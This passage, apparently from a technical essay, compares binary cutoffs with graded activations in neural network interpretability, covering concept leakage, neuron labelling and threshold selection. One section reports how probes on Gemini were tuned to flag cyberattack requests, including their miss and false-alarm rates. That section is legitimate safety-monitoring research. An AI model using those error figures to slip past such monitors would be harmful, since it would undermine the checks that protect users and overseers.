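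These results show that thresholded activations can support useful reasoning, but none of the tasks compares the Boolean engine with a graded one. A graded engine could account for how probabilities combine. Suppose that "Bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" each have a calibrated probability of 0.6 and are independent. All three pass a cutoff of 0.5, so the Boolean engine derives the Golden Gate Bridge, although the probability that all three are present is only 0.6³, or 0.22. The opposite error can occur with "or". If each of 14 independent harm categories has a probability of 0.1, none passes the cutoff and the engine finds nothing unsafe, but the probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or 0.77. Real concepts are rarely independent, so the figures would differ in practice. *ActivationReasoning* suggests probabilistic engines as a future extension.

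On PrOntoQA with Gemma, automatic cutoffs and a hand-set value of 14 gave almost the same accuracy, between 93 and 94 per cent. But the system was sensitive to a less obvious cutoff, the number of strongest features it keeps for each token before calculating any concept scores. Keeping two gave the same accuracy, while keeping three reduced it to between 63 and 66 per cent.

### Labelling neurons by concept induction

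Concept induction uses logic to describe the inputs that activate a neuron. A researcher collects positive examples, which activate the neuron strongly, and negative examples, which activate it weakly or not at all. A program then searches a body of background knowledge for an expression, such as "mountain and bushes", that is true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones. The method needs cutoffs to separate the two sets of examples.

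Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, applied it to 64 neurons in an image classifier, using about two million classes from Wikipedia as background knowledge. An image counted as positive for a neuron if it reached at least 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum activation, and as negative if it reached at most 20 per cent. One neuron, which the program labelled "crosswalk", had a maximum of 10.90, so its positive images were at 8.72 or above and its negative images at 2.18 or below.

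They then tested each label on new images from Google and confirmed the twenty labels for which at least 80 per cent of the images activated the neuron. Others failed completely. None of the 87 images for "paper towels and jar" activated the corresponding neuron, although the label had scored 0.999 on the original images. Correct exclusions count towards that score, so they can raise it just as they raise accuracy on a rare concept. In a further test, one of the twenty confirmed labels, "building", failed because its neuron did not respond significantly more strongly to buildings than to other images. A definite claim has the advantage that new data can show it is wrong.

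The same study also shows how easily the meaning of "activates" can change. It reports that 43 of 47 further crosswalk images activated the neuron at 8.72 or more. The mean activation across all 47 would then have to be at least 7.98, but the reported mean is 4.17. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, give some of the same percentages in two tables, once for activations above 80 per cent of the maximum and once for activations above zero. Only the second description fits the means, so the labels probably passed a much weaker test than the stated one. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues call the 80 and 20 per cent cutoffs a "best guess".

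Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, extended the method to three-second clips of music. They lowered the positive cutoff from 80 to 60 per cent of a neuron's maximum and kept the negative cutoff at 20 per cent. The program treats clips between the two cutoffs as neutral and ignores them, so that borderline clips don't blur the contrast between positive and negative examples. If a neuron's maximum is 10, a clip that activates it at 7 is now a positive example, but would have been neutral under the old cutoff.

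The descriptions of the clips also depend on cutoffs. A clip counts as "loud" if its energy is in the top quarter of the training data and "soft" if it is in the bottom quarter, with no label in between. These terms appear in neuron labels such as "noisy and soft". Das and Hitzler confirmed a label if at least five of only ten matching clips reached 60 per cent of the neuron's maximum activation, and then tested it statistically. Seven of 32 neurons passed both steps in a genre classifier and nine of 32 in an instrument classifier. Das and Hitzler call the activation cutoffs heuristic and warn that other values may produce other labels.

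A defender of grades can object that these yes-or-no labels describe only the ends of a neuron's range and leave an activation at 40 per cent of the maximum unexplained. One unusually strong input can also shift both cutoffs, because they depend on the maximum. The final statistical test, the Mann–Whitney U test, compares the ranks of the activations and doesn't use the cutoffs, so part of the evidence for the labels comes from graded values.

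### Leakage through graded scores

Some of the extra information that defenders of graded scores value may have nothing to do with the concept. The clearest evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, in which a part called the head turns the predicted concepts into a final answer. The head receives graded scores in a soft bottleneck and ones and zeros in a hard one.

A score leaks if it contains more information about the answer than the true concept label does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) writes this as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where Ĉ is the model's representation of the concept, C the true label and Y the answer. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

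In an early demonstration, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021) removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and then trained a head to tell odd from even using only those two outputs. No image showed a four or a five, so the true concept labels were useless for the task. Accuracy should therefore have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent.

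The network had learned the concepts before anyone introduced the odd-or-even task, so training on that task could not have put the answer in its scores. The leak arises because a graded score depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary. Different digits lie at different distances, so the head can use the scores to tell them apart. A cutoff that correctly turned every score into zero would have removed the leak. More generally, two yes-or-no concepts allow only four combinations, and k of them can carry at most k bits, whereas graded scores have no such limit.

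But with enough concepts, hard labels also carry unintended information. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless concepts by cutting the space of images at random. With one such concept, a head predicted odd or even with 56 per cent accuracy from hard labels and 59 per cent from soft scores. With 100 concepts, accuracy was 78 per cent from hard labels and 92 per cent from soft scores. A cutoff restricts leakage but doesn't guarantee that the head relies on what the concepts mean.

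Researchers have since developed several ways to measure leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats the accuracy achievable with the true concept labels as a ceiling and counts anything above it as leakage, which would be 19 percentage points in the digit example. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes a similar comparison using F1, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the extra information directly, but tests its measure mainly on synthetic data.

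Leakage matters most when a person corrects a concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a hard bottleneck as a step function placed before the head, so the person only has to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. A soft bottleneck has no obvious number for "present", and a common solution is to use the 95th percentile of the concept's activations. If the old score also carried leaked information, replacing it can make the final answer worse. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports such drops in accuracy when groups of concepts were corrected in soft models. Hard models leaked little, but they started with far lower accuracy than the paper's own models, which are trained with a penalty on excess information. The hard models also improved slowly when only a few concepts were corrected.

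Espinosa Zarlenga defends grades, replying that some leakage is benign and often necessary because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If a model must recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales, a strict bottleneck removes information it needs. He proposes training the model to answer well when a person has corrected every concept, so that leaked information remains useful without interfering with corrections.

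*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) found that the proposed training did not reliably prevent corrections from making answers worse when people corrected only a few concepts, as they usually do. The paper also proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting the proposed conditions for benign leakage. Adding a penalty whenever a further correction increases the error greatly reduced the problem. The proof concerns models with an extra channel for information outside the named concepts, so applying a cutoff to the concepts alone would not remove the risk.

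Soft scores don't always leak. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that CREAM, a soft model, avoids leakage by the paper's own measure. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in a model whose head reads continuous activations, but none in a model whose head reads definite concept values. The second model keeps uncertainty by averaging the head's predictions, weighted by how probable those values are.

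## The case for the full profile: degrees carry meaning

An interpreter who keeps the full activation profile can apply any cutoff later and retains degrees of activation that can't be recovered from a list of ones and zeros. Defenders of the profile also make the stronger claim that these degrees carry meaning, so even a weak activation is informative and not just a failed detection. They can still keep the lattice, even though it seemed to require a cutoff.

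### A lattice with graded membership

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that a language model's representations of objects and attributes contain a concept lattice. The objects are terms such as "eagle", and the attributes are properties such as "can fly". Each attribute has a direction d in the space of representations, and each object g has a representation v. Xiong gives every pair a degree of membership:

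P(g has the attribute) = sigmoid(α(v·d − τ)).

Here τ is a cutoff for that attribute, and α is a positive number that sets how sharply membership rises around it. An object whose projection exceeds the cutoff by 0.5 has a degree of 0.62 if α is 1 and 0.99 if α is 10. As α grows, every degree approaches 0 or 1, so a hard cutoff is a limiting case of the formula.

For a concept C with n example representations, Xiong averages the projections on each attribute m:

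π_C(m) = (1/n) × (v₁·d_m + … + v_n·d_m).

These averages form the concept's profile, which Xiong scales to length one. Averaging hides how much the examples vary. An average of 0.3 could mean that every example has a value of 0.3, or that three in ten have 1 and the rest have 0.

An eagle is a kind of bird because it has the attributes of birds along with some of its own. The inclusion score turns this idea into a number:

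inclusion of A in B = Σ φ(π_B(m)) · sigmoid(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)), where φ(x) = ln(1 + e^x).

The sums run over all attributes. The function φ gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B, so the score is high when A is also strong in those attributes. The profiles below are invented.

| | Has feathers | Can fly | Hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of "bird" | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Profile of "eagle" | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
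| φ of "bird" | 1.081 | 1.081 | 0.540 |
| Sigmoid of "eagle" | 0.609 | 0.609 | 0.685 |
| φ of "eagle" | 0.940 | 0.940 | 1.156 |
| Sigmoid of "bird" | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.417 |

The inclusion of "eagle" in "bird" is (1.081 × 0.609 + 1.081 × 0.609 + 0.540 × 0.685) / (1.081 + 1.081 + 0.540), or 0.62. Swapping the two concepts gives 0.57, mainly because birds in general score low on hunting. The measure therefore favours "an eagle is a bird" over "a bird is an eagle". A cutoff of 0 on the profiles would give the same answer. But a cutoff of 0.5 would discard the two values of 0.44, which the graded score still uses, and leave the eagle with only hunting and no connection with birds.

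However, the inclusion score isn't a proportion. Every set fully includes itself, but "bird" scores only 0.61 for inclusion in itself. Scores also get closer together as profiles gain attributes. In a profile of unit length with 100 attributes, a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.1, so the formula can only produce scores between about 0.475 and 0.525. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer to whether eagles are birds still has to choose a cutoff carefully, this time for the inclusion score.

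Xiong also proves that the graded memberships yield a complete lattice at every confidence level δ between 0 and 1, if an attribute counts as present whenever its degree is at least δ. But every table of ones and zeros has such a lattice, even one filled in at random, so the existence of a lattice is no evidence that its cutoff is right. Raising δ can only remove entries from the table, and this can change which formal concepts the lattice contains. In the earlier example with four sentences, "joy and fear" was a formal concept at a cutoff of 0.4 but not at 0.5. Someone who has kept the degrees can build the lattice at many levels and see which formal concepts survive a wide range of cutoffs.

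Xiong tested the hypothesis on five parts of WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. GPT-4o proposed the attributes and marked which objects had them. Xiong estimated a direction for each attribute in three small language models. In the first test, Xiong predicted individual attributes using a hard cutoff halfway between the average projections of objects with and without the attribute. In the second, Xiong used the inclusion score to predict which concepts WordNet places under which others. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with F1 as a percentage. The baseline is a simpler method based on averages.

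| Domain | Objects | Attributes | F1, attributes | F1, hierarchy | F1, hierarchy, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Gemma 7B gave similar results. Mistral 7B did worse on the hierarchy, and its F1 of 57.1 for plants was below the baseline's 60.5. Among Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did better mainly on the abstract domains (events and cognition).

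These results suggest that graded profiles contain much of WordNet's hierarchy. They don't show that the degrees are necessary, because the experiments compare ways of finding directions and never compare graded profiles with binary ones. Also, the attribute scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, which may contain errors.

Xiong's graded operations for combining two concepts are less convincing. The most general concept that falls under both A and B should have all the attributes of both, which suggests taking the larger of the two values for each attribute. Xiong's geometric definition requires all the attributes, but the graded formula takes the smaller value. For "horse" and "zebra", the top results include "pony", "stallion" and "foal", which are related to horses but not kinds of zebra. On 200 pairs from each domain, the method still ranked WordNet's answers higher than the baselines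 did.

The approach also assumes that each attribute lies along a straight line. Xiong acknowledges that this may fail for cyclic concepts such as the months of the year, where no single direction runs from January to December and back to January.

### One neuron at several strengths

Using one cutoff for a unit makes most sense if a stronger activation means more of the same concept. Research on image networks has cast doubt on this since 2017, when *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues) introduced an automatic method for labelling neurons. For each neuron, the method finds the activation value that only 0.5 per cent of positions across all images exceed. It marks those positions and compares them with the labelled areas for 1,197 concepts. The score for a concept is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover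 together. A neuron counts as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

The method ignores 99.5 per cent of each neuron's activations, and the choice of cutoff affects the labels. Zhou and colleagues varied the share kept from 0.25 to 4 per cent in one layer of AlexNet, an early image network. With looser cutoffs, more neurons received labels for colours and textures. At a tight cutoff, one neuron matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a loose one the best label for both was "brown". Zhou and colleagues chose the tight cutoff because they wanted to find specific concepts. A defender of the full profile would reply that a neuron's tight-cutoff and loose-cutoff labels both describe it, at different strengths of activation.

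Part of this shift is arithmetic, however. Suppose a concept covers 0.1 per cent of the pixels and the marked area covers 4 per cent. Even if the marked area contains the whole concept, the score is 0.1 / 4 = 0.025, which is too low for the neuron to count as a detector. If the marked area covered 0.5 per cent, the score could reach 0.2. Loosening the cutoff therefore rules out small objects regardless of what the neuron responds to.

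*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* addressed this by explaining each range of activations separately. It used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for the three-concept formula that best matched each range, such as "black or blue or sky". As a control, it ran the same search on untrained networks, whose neurons haven't learned any concepts. That search returned combinations of colours and very general concepts, so the study treats such labels as defaults and calls a range that receives one "unspecialised".

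| Activation range | Average overlap score, ResNet18 | Unspecialised, ResNet18 | Unspecialised, DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

In ResNet18, the lowest activation range had the highest overlap score but the least informative labels. Defenders of the full profile have to concede that the weakest activations had almost no specific content. But the third and fourth ranges nearly always had specific labels, and a method that uses only the top 0.5 per cent of activations would miss them.

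The layer studied in the other network, DenseNet161, keeps negative activations, whereas the one in ResNet18 replaces them with zero. In DenseNet161, values near zero fell into the third range, which was almost always unspecialised, while the most negative values usually had specific labels. A rule that counts everything below a cutoff as "absent" would treat these two ranges the same.

Some neurons became more specific as their activation rose, such as one that responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Another had labels for a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different ranges. The researchers inspected 128 neurons and judged that about 85 per cent responded to unrelated concepts across the five ranges. Mu and Andreas had earlier put the figure at 31 per cent for the highest activations alone. The judgements are subjective, and an unrelated label is more likely to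 turn up in five ranges than in one.

Even a single range can contain several kinds of concept. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) examined one activation range of a neuron in a network trained on birds. Depending on the level of detail, the best explanation referred to species, birds of certain colours or particular body parts.

### Concepts in the middle of a range

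Language models show a similar pattern. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded neuron activations in BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B on texts labelled by class, such as news articles about world events, sport, business or technology. For a given neuron and class, the activations roughly formed a bell curve. Between 91 and almost 100 per cent of Llama's neurons passed a test that allowed a deviation of up to 10 percentage points from a normal distribution. In the most active neurons, the curves for different classes often had different centres.

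In one Llama neuron, examples near the centre of the technology curve were about computer chips. Examples at the upper edge mixed technology with business matters such as subscription plans, and those at the lower edge mixed it with sport and world news. If this pattern holds more widely, no single cutoff can isolate the articles about chips, because any cutoff low enough to include them would also include the business articles.

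To test whether such ranges matter to the model's answers, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one class at a time. They assigned each class the range within 2.5 standard deviations of its average activation, set activations in that range to zero, and compared the result with setting the whole neuron to zero. Ideally, accuracy would collapse for the target class and stay the same for the others. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

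| Model and texts | Target class, whole neuron | Other classes, whole neuron | Target class, range only | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −10.3 | −73.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia topics | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −69.6 | −79.7 | −59.4 |
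| Llama, encyclopaedia topics | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

The narrower intervention hurt performance on the target class about as much as setting whole neurons to zero, and hurt performance on the other classes less. It also did less damage to Llama's general ability to predict text. In the news experiment, it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.0 to 8.0, while zeroing whole neurons raised it to 12.8. In BERT, the two methods had almost the same effect on accuracy for every class.

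Llama's results cast doubt on Haider and colleagues' description of the overlap between classes as limited. A range of 2.5 standard deviations on each side is wide. If two classes have bell curves of equal width with centres one standard deviation apart, the range for one contains 93 per cent of the other's activations. If the centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart, it still contains half. The range method also changes fewer activations than the whole-neuron method, so it would probably do less collateral damage even if the ranges had little meaning. Comparing it with changes to an equal number of randomly chosen activations would be a stricter test.

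Middling values can also expose a mistake in what a network has learned. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained an image network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts. In the training images, the squares tended to be on the left, so position was a misleading clue. The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares whose positions did not reveal the bias. But three of six random images with scores near zero were other shapes on the left.

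O'Mahony and colleagues then applied this idea to two sets of photographs, one in which water birds usually appear in front of water and another in which most people with blond hair are women. They selected images with scores near zero, removed those with doubtful labels and clustered the rest by their internal representations. A person inspected the clusters for misleading patterns, and the researchers retrained the network's final layer on a more balanced selection. They measured accuracy on the group where the network did worst, such as blond men.

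| Method | Water birds, worst group | Water birds, average | Blond hair, worst group | Blond hair, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 68.4% | 98.1% | 47.8% | 95.4% |
| GEORGE, which groups all images | 76.2% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| Retraining with mid-range images | 87.8% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 90.9% |

GEORGE, an earlier method, also groups images without knowing which ones break the pattern, but it doesn't first select those in the middle of the range. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the selection may not explain the whole gain. The study used the network's output scores, and O'Mahony and colleagues leave the middle range of hidden units to future work. Still, a cutoff at zero would have divided these images into "present" and "absent" without showing that they were borderline.

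### Putting different concepts on one scale

The main objection to reading a profile as a whole is that its values may not be comparable. One neuron might range from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 0.5. Two probes may differ in their base rates or in how strongly their training penalised large weights. A sentence that scores 0.44 for fear and 0.31 for surprise therefore isn't necessarily more fearful than surprising. A shared cutoff has the same problem, but a graded profile may make the comparison look more exact than it is.

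Xiong's scaling to length one gives the profiles of different concepts the same length, but an attribute with large projections everywhere will still dominate each profile. To compare attributes, a researcher has to look at how each one behaves across many inputs. There are three common ways to do this.

**Standardising** a unit's activation means subtracting the unit's average over a reference set of inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. The result is how many standard deviations the activation is above or below average. Haider and colleagues define their ranges similarly, but take the average and standard deviation from a single class.

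A **percentile rank** is the share of reference inputs with a lower value. The 0.5 per cent rule of Zhou and colleagues sets the cutoff at the 99.5th percentile.

**Log-odds relative to the base rate** require a calibrated probability p and a base rate r:

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(r / (1 − r)).

This removes the base-rate term from the earlier formula for logit p, so the concept's rarity no longer affects the result. The result is now the logarithm of how much more likely the evidence is when the concept is present than when it is absent.

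The table applies all three to the sentence about starting a new job, using the same scores as before. The base rates, averages and standard deviations are invented, and the percentile ranks assume normal distributions.

| Emotion | Sigmoid output | Score | Average score (standard deviation) | Standardised | Percentile | Base rate | Log-odds relative to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
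| Joy | 0.71 | 0.90 | −1.2 (1.6) | 1.31 | 90 | 30% | 1.75 |
| Fear | 0.44 | −0.24 | −3.0 (1.5) | 1.84 | 97 | 10% | 1.96 |
| Surprise | 0.31 | −0.80 | −3.7 (1.2) | 2.42 | 99 | 5% | 2.14 |
| Sadness | 0.06 | −2.75 | −3.0 (1.5) | 0.17 | 57 | 10% | −0.55 |
| Anger | 0.03 | −3.48 | −3.2 (1.4) | −0.20 | 42 | 8% | −1.04 |
| Disgust | 0.01 | −4.60 | −5.1 (1.0) | 0.50 | 69 | 1% | 0.00 |

Joy has the highest output, but all three conversions put surprise first and joy third. The evidence multiplied the odds of surprise by about 8.5 and the odds of joy by about 5.7. Joy is still the most probable emotion because it was much more common to begin with. The sigmoid outputs are therefore better for finding which labels probably apply, while a converted column is better for finding what distinguishes this sentence from others.

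Sadness is slightly above average on the standardised scale, yet its log-odds are negative. Both values are correct because most sentences score very low for sadness and a few score high, which pulls the base rate above a typical sentence's score. A score can therefore be higher than usual and still be evidence against the concept.

Each conversion has weaknesses. Standardising works poorly for a sparse autoencoder feature that is nearly always zero, because its standard deviation is so small that almost any activation looks extreme. Percentile ranks are less sensitive to outliers but discard distances, so the highest value in the reference set has the same rank whether it exceeds the next by a little or a lot. They also put the same share of inputs above a given percentile for every concept, however rare the concept is. Log-odds need calibrated outputs and a reliable base rate, which a neuron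 or a projection doesn't provide by itself. All three can change with the reference set, so a profile on any of these scales needs a description of that set.

### What a graded value measures

Even on a common scale, a degree can represent different things, such as how likely a label is or how intense an emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues found signs that their emotion vectors respond to something like intensity. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain and changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous amounts. The activations of the emotion vectors varied with the dose.

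The strength of these activations was also related to the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then ranked the activities by how often it preferred them. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with this ranking at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Yes-or-no versions of the vectors might preserve some of this relationship, but the correlations show that the differences between graded values are not random.

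A calibrated probability is a different kind of quantity and need not be the model's own degree of belief. For example, if 10 per cent of sentences express fear, a probe that assigns every sentence a probability of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, but its output contains no information about what the model represents. Two useful probes can also both be calibrated yet disagree about a particular sentence, because they draw on different parts of the representation.

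*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* examined this question in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Its probes estimated the probability that a statement P was true, false or neither, and did the same for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". Under the study's logic, the conditional can be true only if P is true, so its probability of being true cannot exceed P's. At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs satisfied this and three similar constraints exactly. The violations were usually modest, with a typical correction per probability of 1.5 percentage points for statements about the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical uses of drugs and 6.2 for definitions of words.

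Small errors in separately measured probabilities would be enough to break the exact constraints, so the violations don't prove that the models lack coherent degrees of belief. The study treats the outputs as estimates of how much support the representation gives a statement.

Beliefs with the same probability can also differ in stability. The study measured a belief's stability as the share of other statements, excluding those judged false, that keep its probability above a threshold when used as the condition x. The threshold is the lowest probability of truth among the statements the probe classified as true, so even this graded measure depends on a cutoff. A statement's probability on its own explained only 39 to 47 per cent of the variation in stability, depending on the subject.

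The researchers then paired statements with similar probabilities but different stability and had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the model's answers. The model's confidence in the less stable statement moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in only 11.

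## The case for a separate cutoff for each concept

A researcher can keep the full profile of graded scores and still give yes-or-no answers by setting a cutoff for a concept only when someone needs a decision about it. The researcher sets each cutoff for a stated purpose, using held-out data, which are labelled examples that the probe was not trained on. Cutoffs differ between concepts because base rates, labelling problems and the consequences of mistakes differ.

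Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, proves that Elkan's rule applies to each concept separately, whatever the other cutoffs are. The rule sets a concept's cutoff from the losses assigned to a miss and a false alarm. If these losses add up to 1 and the probabilities are estimates, the extra loss per decision is at most the average error in the probabilities. A shared cutoff treats the ratio of the two losses as the same for every concept.

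Researchers who can't quantify these costs need another way to choose a cutoff. The table compares the default cutoff of 0.5 with five other procedures. It uses the earlier example of a calibrated probe with a base rate of 1 per cent and a separation of 2 between inputs with and without the concept.

| Procedure | Cutoff | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 10% | 67% | 0.17 |
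| Highest F1 | 0.16 | 32% | 32% | 0.32 |
| False positive rate of 1% | 0.125 | 37% | 27% | 0.32 |
| Weighted error rates (50 to 5) | 0.09 | 44% | 22% | 0.29 |
| Natural break | 0.001 | 98% | 2% | 0.04 |
| Declared share equal to base rate | 0.16 | 32% | 32% | 0.32 |

### The highest F1

1. Run the probe on the held-out examples and sort them by score.
2. Try a cutoff midway between each pair of neighbouring scores, and calculate F1 for each.
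3. Keep the cutoff with the highest F1.

*InterPLM* (2024) uses a coarser search to match sparse autoencoder features from a protein model with known protein properties. It tries five cutoffs between 0 and 0.8 for each feature-concept pair.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when outputs are calibrated, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1. F1 is 2T / (D + P), where T is the number of correct detections, D the number of inputs declared to have the concept, and P the number that really have it. Suppose a researcher lowers the cutoff just enough to declare one more input, which has the concept with probability p. On average, this adds 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. The fraction grows if the ratio of these additions, 2p, is greater than the fraction itself, so F1 rises until p has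 fallen to F1 / 2. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

In the example, the best F1 is 0.32, so the cutoff is 0.16. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the cutoff can't exceed 0.5.

The theorem can also be used to check calibration. In SamLowe's emotion classifier, gratitude had a tuned F1 of 0.92 and a cutoff of 0.45, close to half its F1. Remorse had an F1 of 0.69, so its cutoff should have been about 0.35, but it was 0.10. Either the classifier's outputs for remorse are too low, or 56 examples were too few to locate the cutoff. Confusion had a cutoff of 0.55, which is impossible for calibrated outputs because half of F1 can't exceed 0.5. The same two explanations are possible there, miscalibrated outputs or too few examples.

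Searching directly for the cutoff doesn't require calibrated outputs. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that the score only has to rank inputs in the same order as their true probabilities, so the method also works for neurons and projections. But no cutoff can correct a wrong ranking. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) used artificial data on which the best possible F1 was 67.5 per cent. Tuning the cutoff raised the best result from 58.0 per cent to that maximum, but logistic regression reached at most 56.5 per cent because the contours of the true probability were curved.

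One awkward consequence of using F1 for interpretation is that whether an input counts as positive depends on the other inputs in the dataset. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an input with a probability of 0.1 counts as positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. If all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the cutoff rises to 1/3, so the same input counts as negative.

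The other concerns probes that have learned nothing. If a probe gives every input the same output, marking the concept as present in every input yields the highest expected F1. Lipton and colleagues encountered this problem when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles. Their compression of the text had probably removed the rare words that identify some terms. With cutoffs tuned for each term's F1, the system assigned "Platypus", whose cutoff was 0.00023, and several other very rare terms to more than a third of the test articles.

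### A fixed false positive rate

1. Collect the scores of held-out inputs that lack the concept.
2. Choose the false positive rate to accept, such as 1 per cent.
3. Set the cutoff at the score that only this share of the inputs exceeds.

In the example, 1 per cent of the inputs without the concept have a projection s above 2.33, where the probe's output is 0.125. With the cutoff there, the probe correctly flags 372 of 100,000 inputs and wrongly flags 990.

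This procedure works on any scale and makes units with different ranges comparable. It also needs no positive examples, although without them the researcher can't tell what recall the cutoff achieves. The main danger is that a low false positive rate may seem more reassuring than it is, because precision can still be low when the concept is rare. With the same cutoff on s, precision would be 81 per cent at a base rate of 10 per cent, but only 4 per cent at a base rate of 0.1 per cent.

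The procedure also assumes that the negative examples lack the concept. If annotators labelled only 40 per cent of the inputs that have the concept, the other 60 per cent would count as negatives. Their high scores would raise the cutoff to about 0.145, and recall would fall from 37 to 34 per cent.

### Weighted error rates

A researcher who cares about both errors can weight them and look for the cutoff with the lowest total. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Their rule is to choose the cutoff that minimises

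weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights.

The sums run over the validation datasets. The weights are

- 5 for the share of attacks missed,
- 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks,
- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic.

Only two of the datasets, short attacks and short ordinary prompts, have a validation split. The rule for choosing the cutoff is therefore to minimise 50 times the false positive rate plus 5 times the miss rate. The weight for hard negatives affects only the error that Kramár and colleagues report on the test data.

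The weights apply to error rates, so weighting false alarms ten times as heavily as misses does not make one false alarm ten times as bad as one miss. In the example with 1,000 positives and 99,000 negatives, one miss adds 5 / 1,000 to the total and one false alarm adds 50 / 99,000. A miss therefore counts about ten times as much as a false alarm, which puts the cutoff at 0.09. If attacks made up one in 100,000 requests, a miss would count about 10,000 times as much. Anyone who reuses these weights should recalculate this ratio for their own base rate.

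Kramár and colleagues compared two weights on misses. With a weight of 1, their selected type of probe missed 17 per cent of short attacks and raised false alarms on 0.2 per cent of ordinary short prompts. With a weight of 5, it missed 9 per cent and raised false alarms on 0.7 per cent. The weights also determined which of 100 training runs they kept, so the cutoff may not explain the whole difference. They also tried hard limits on the false positive rate, but found the resulting jumps confusing. Under a hard limit, a single extra false alarm can make an acceptable cutoff unacceptable.

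They also show a benefit of keeping the graded score, which lets a probe use two cutoffs. The probe lets through requests that score below the lower cutoff as harmless, flags those above the upper one, and passes the rest to a full language model. With the cutoffs that gave the lowest error, the probe passed fewer than 10 per cent of requests to the model. This combination had a lower measured error than the probe or the model alone, although the error bars overlapped.

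### A natural break in the activations

Sometimes there are no labels at all. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, needed to know which sentences activate a sparse autoencoder feature. A cutoff of zero was unreliable because features often had tiny non-zero activations that came from noise or from the autoencoder itself. Their solution was a method called Jenks natural breaks:

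1. Sort the feature's activations on all sentences.
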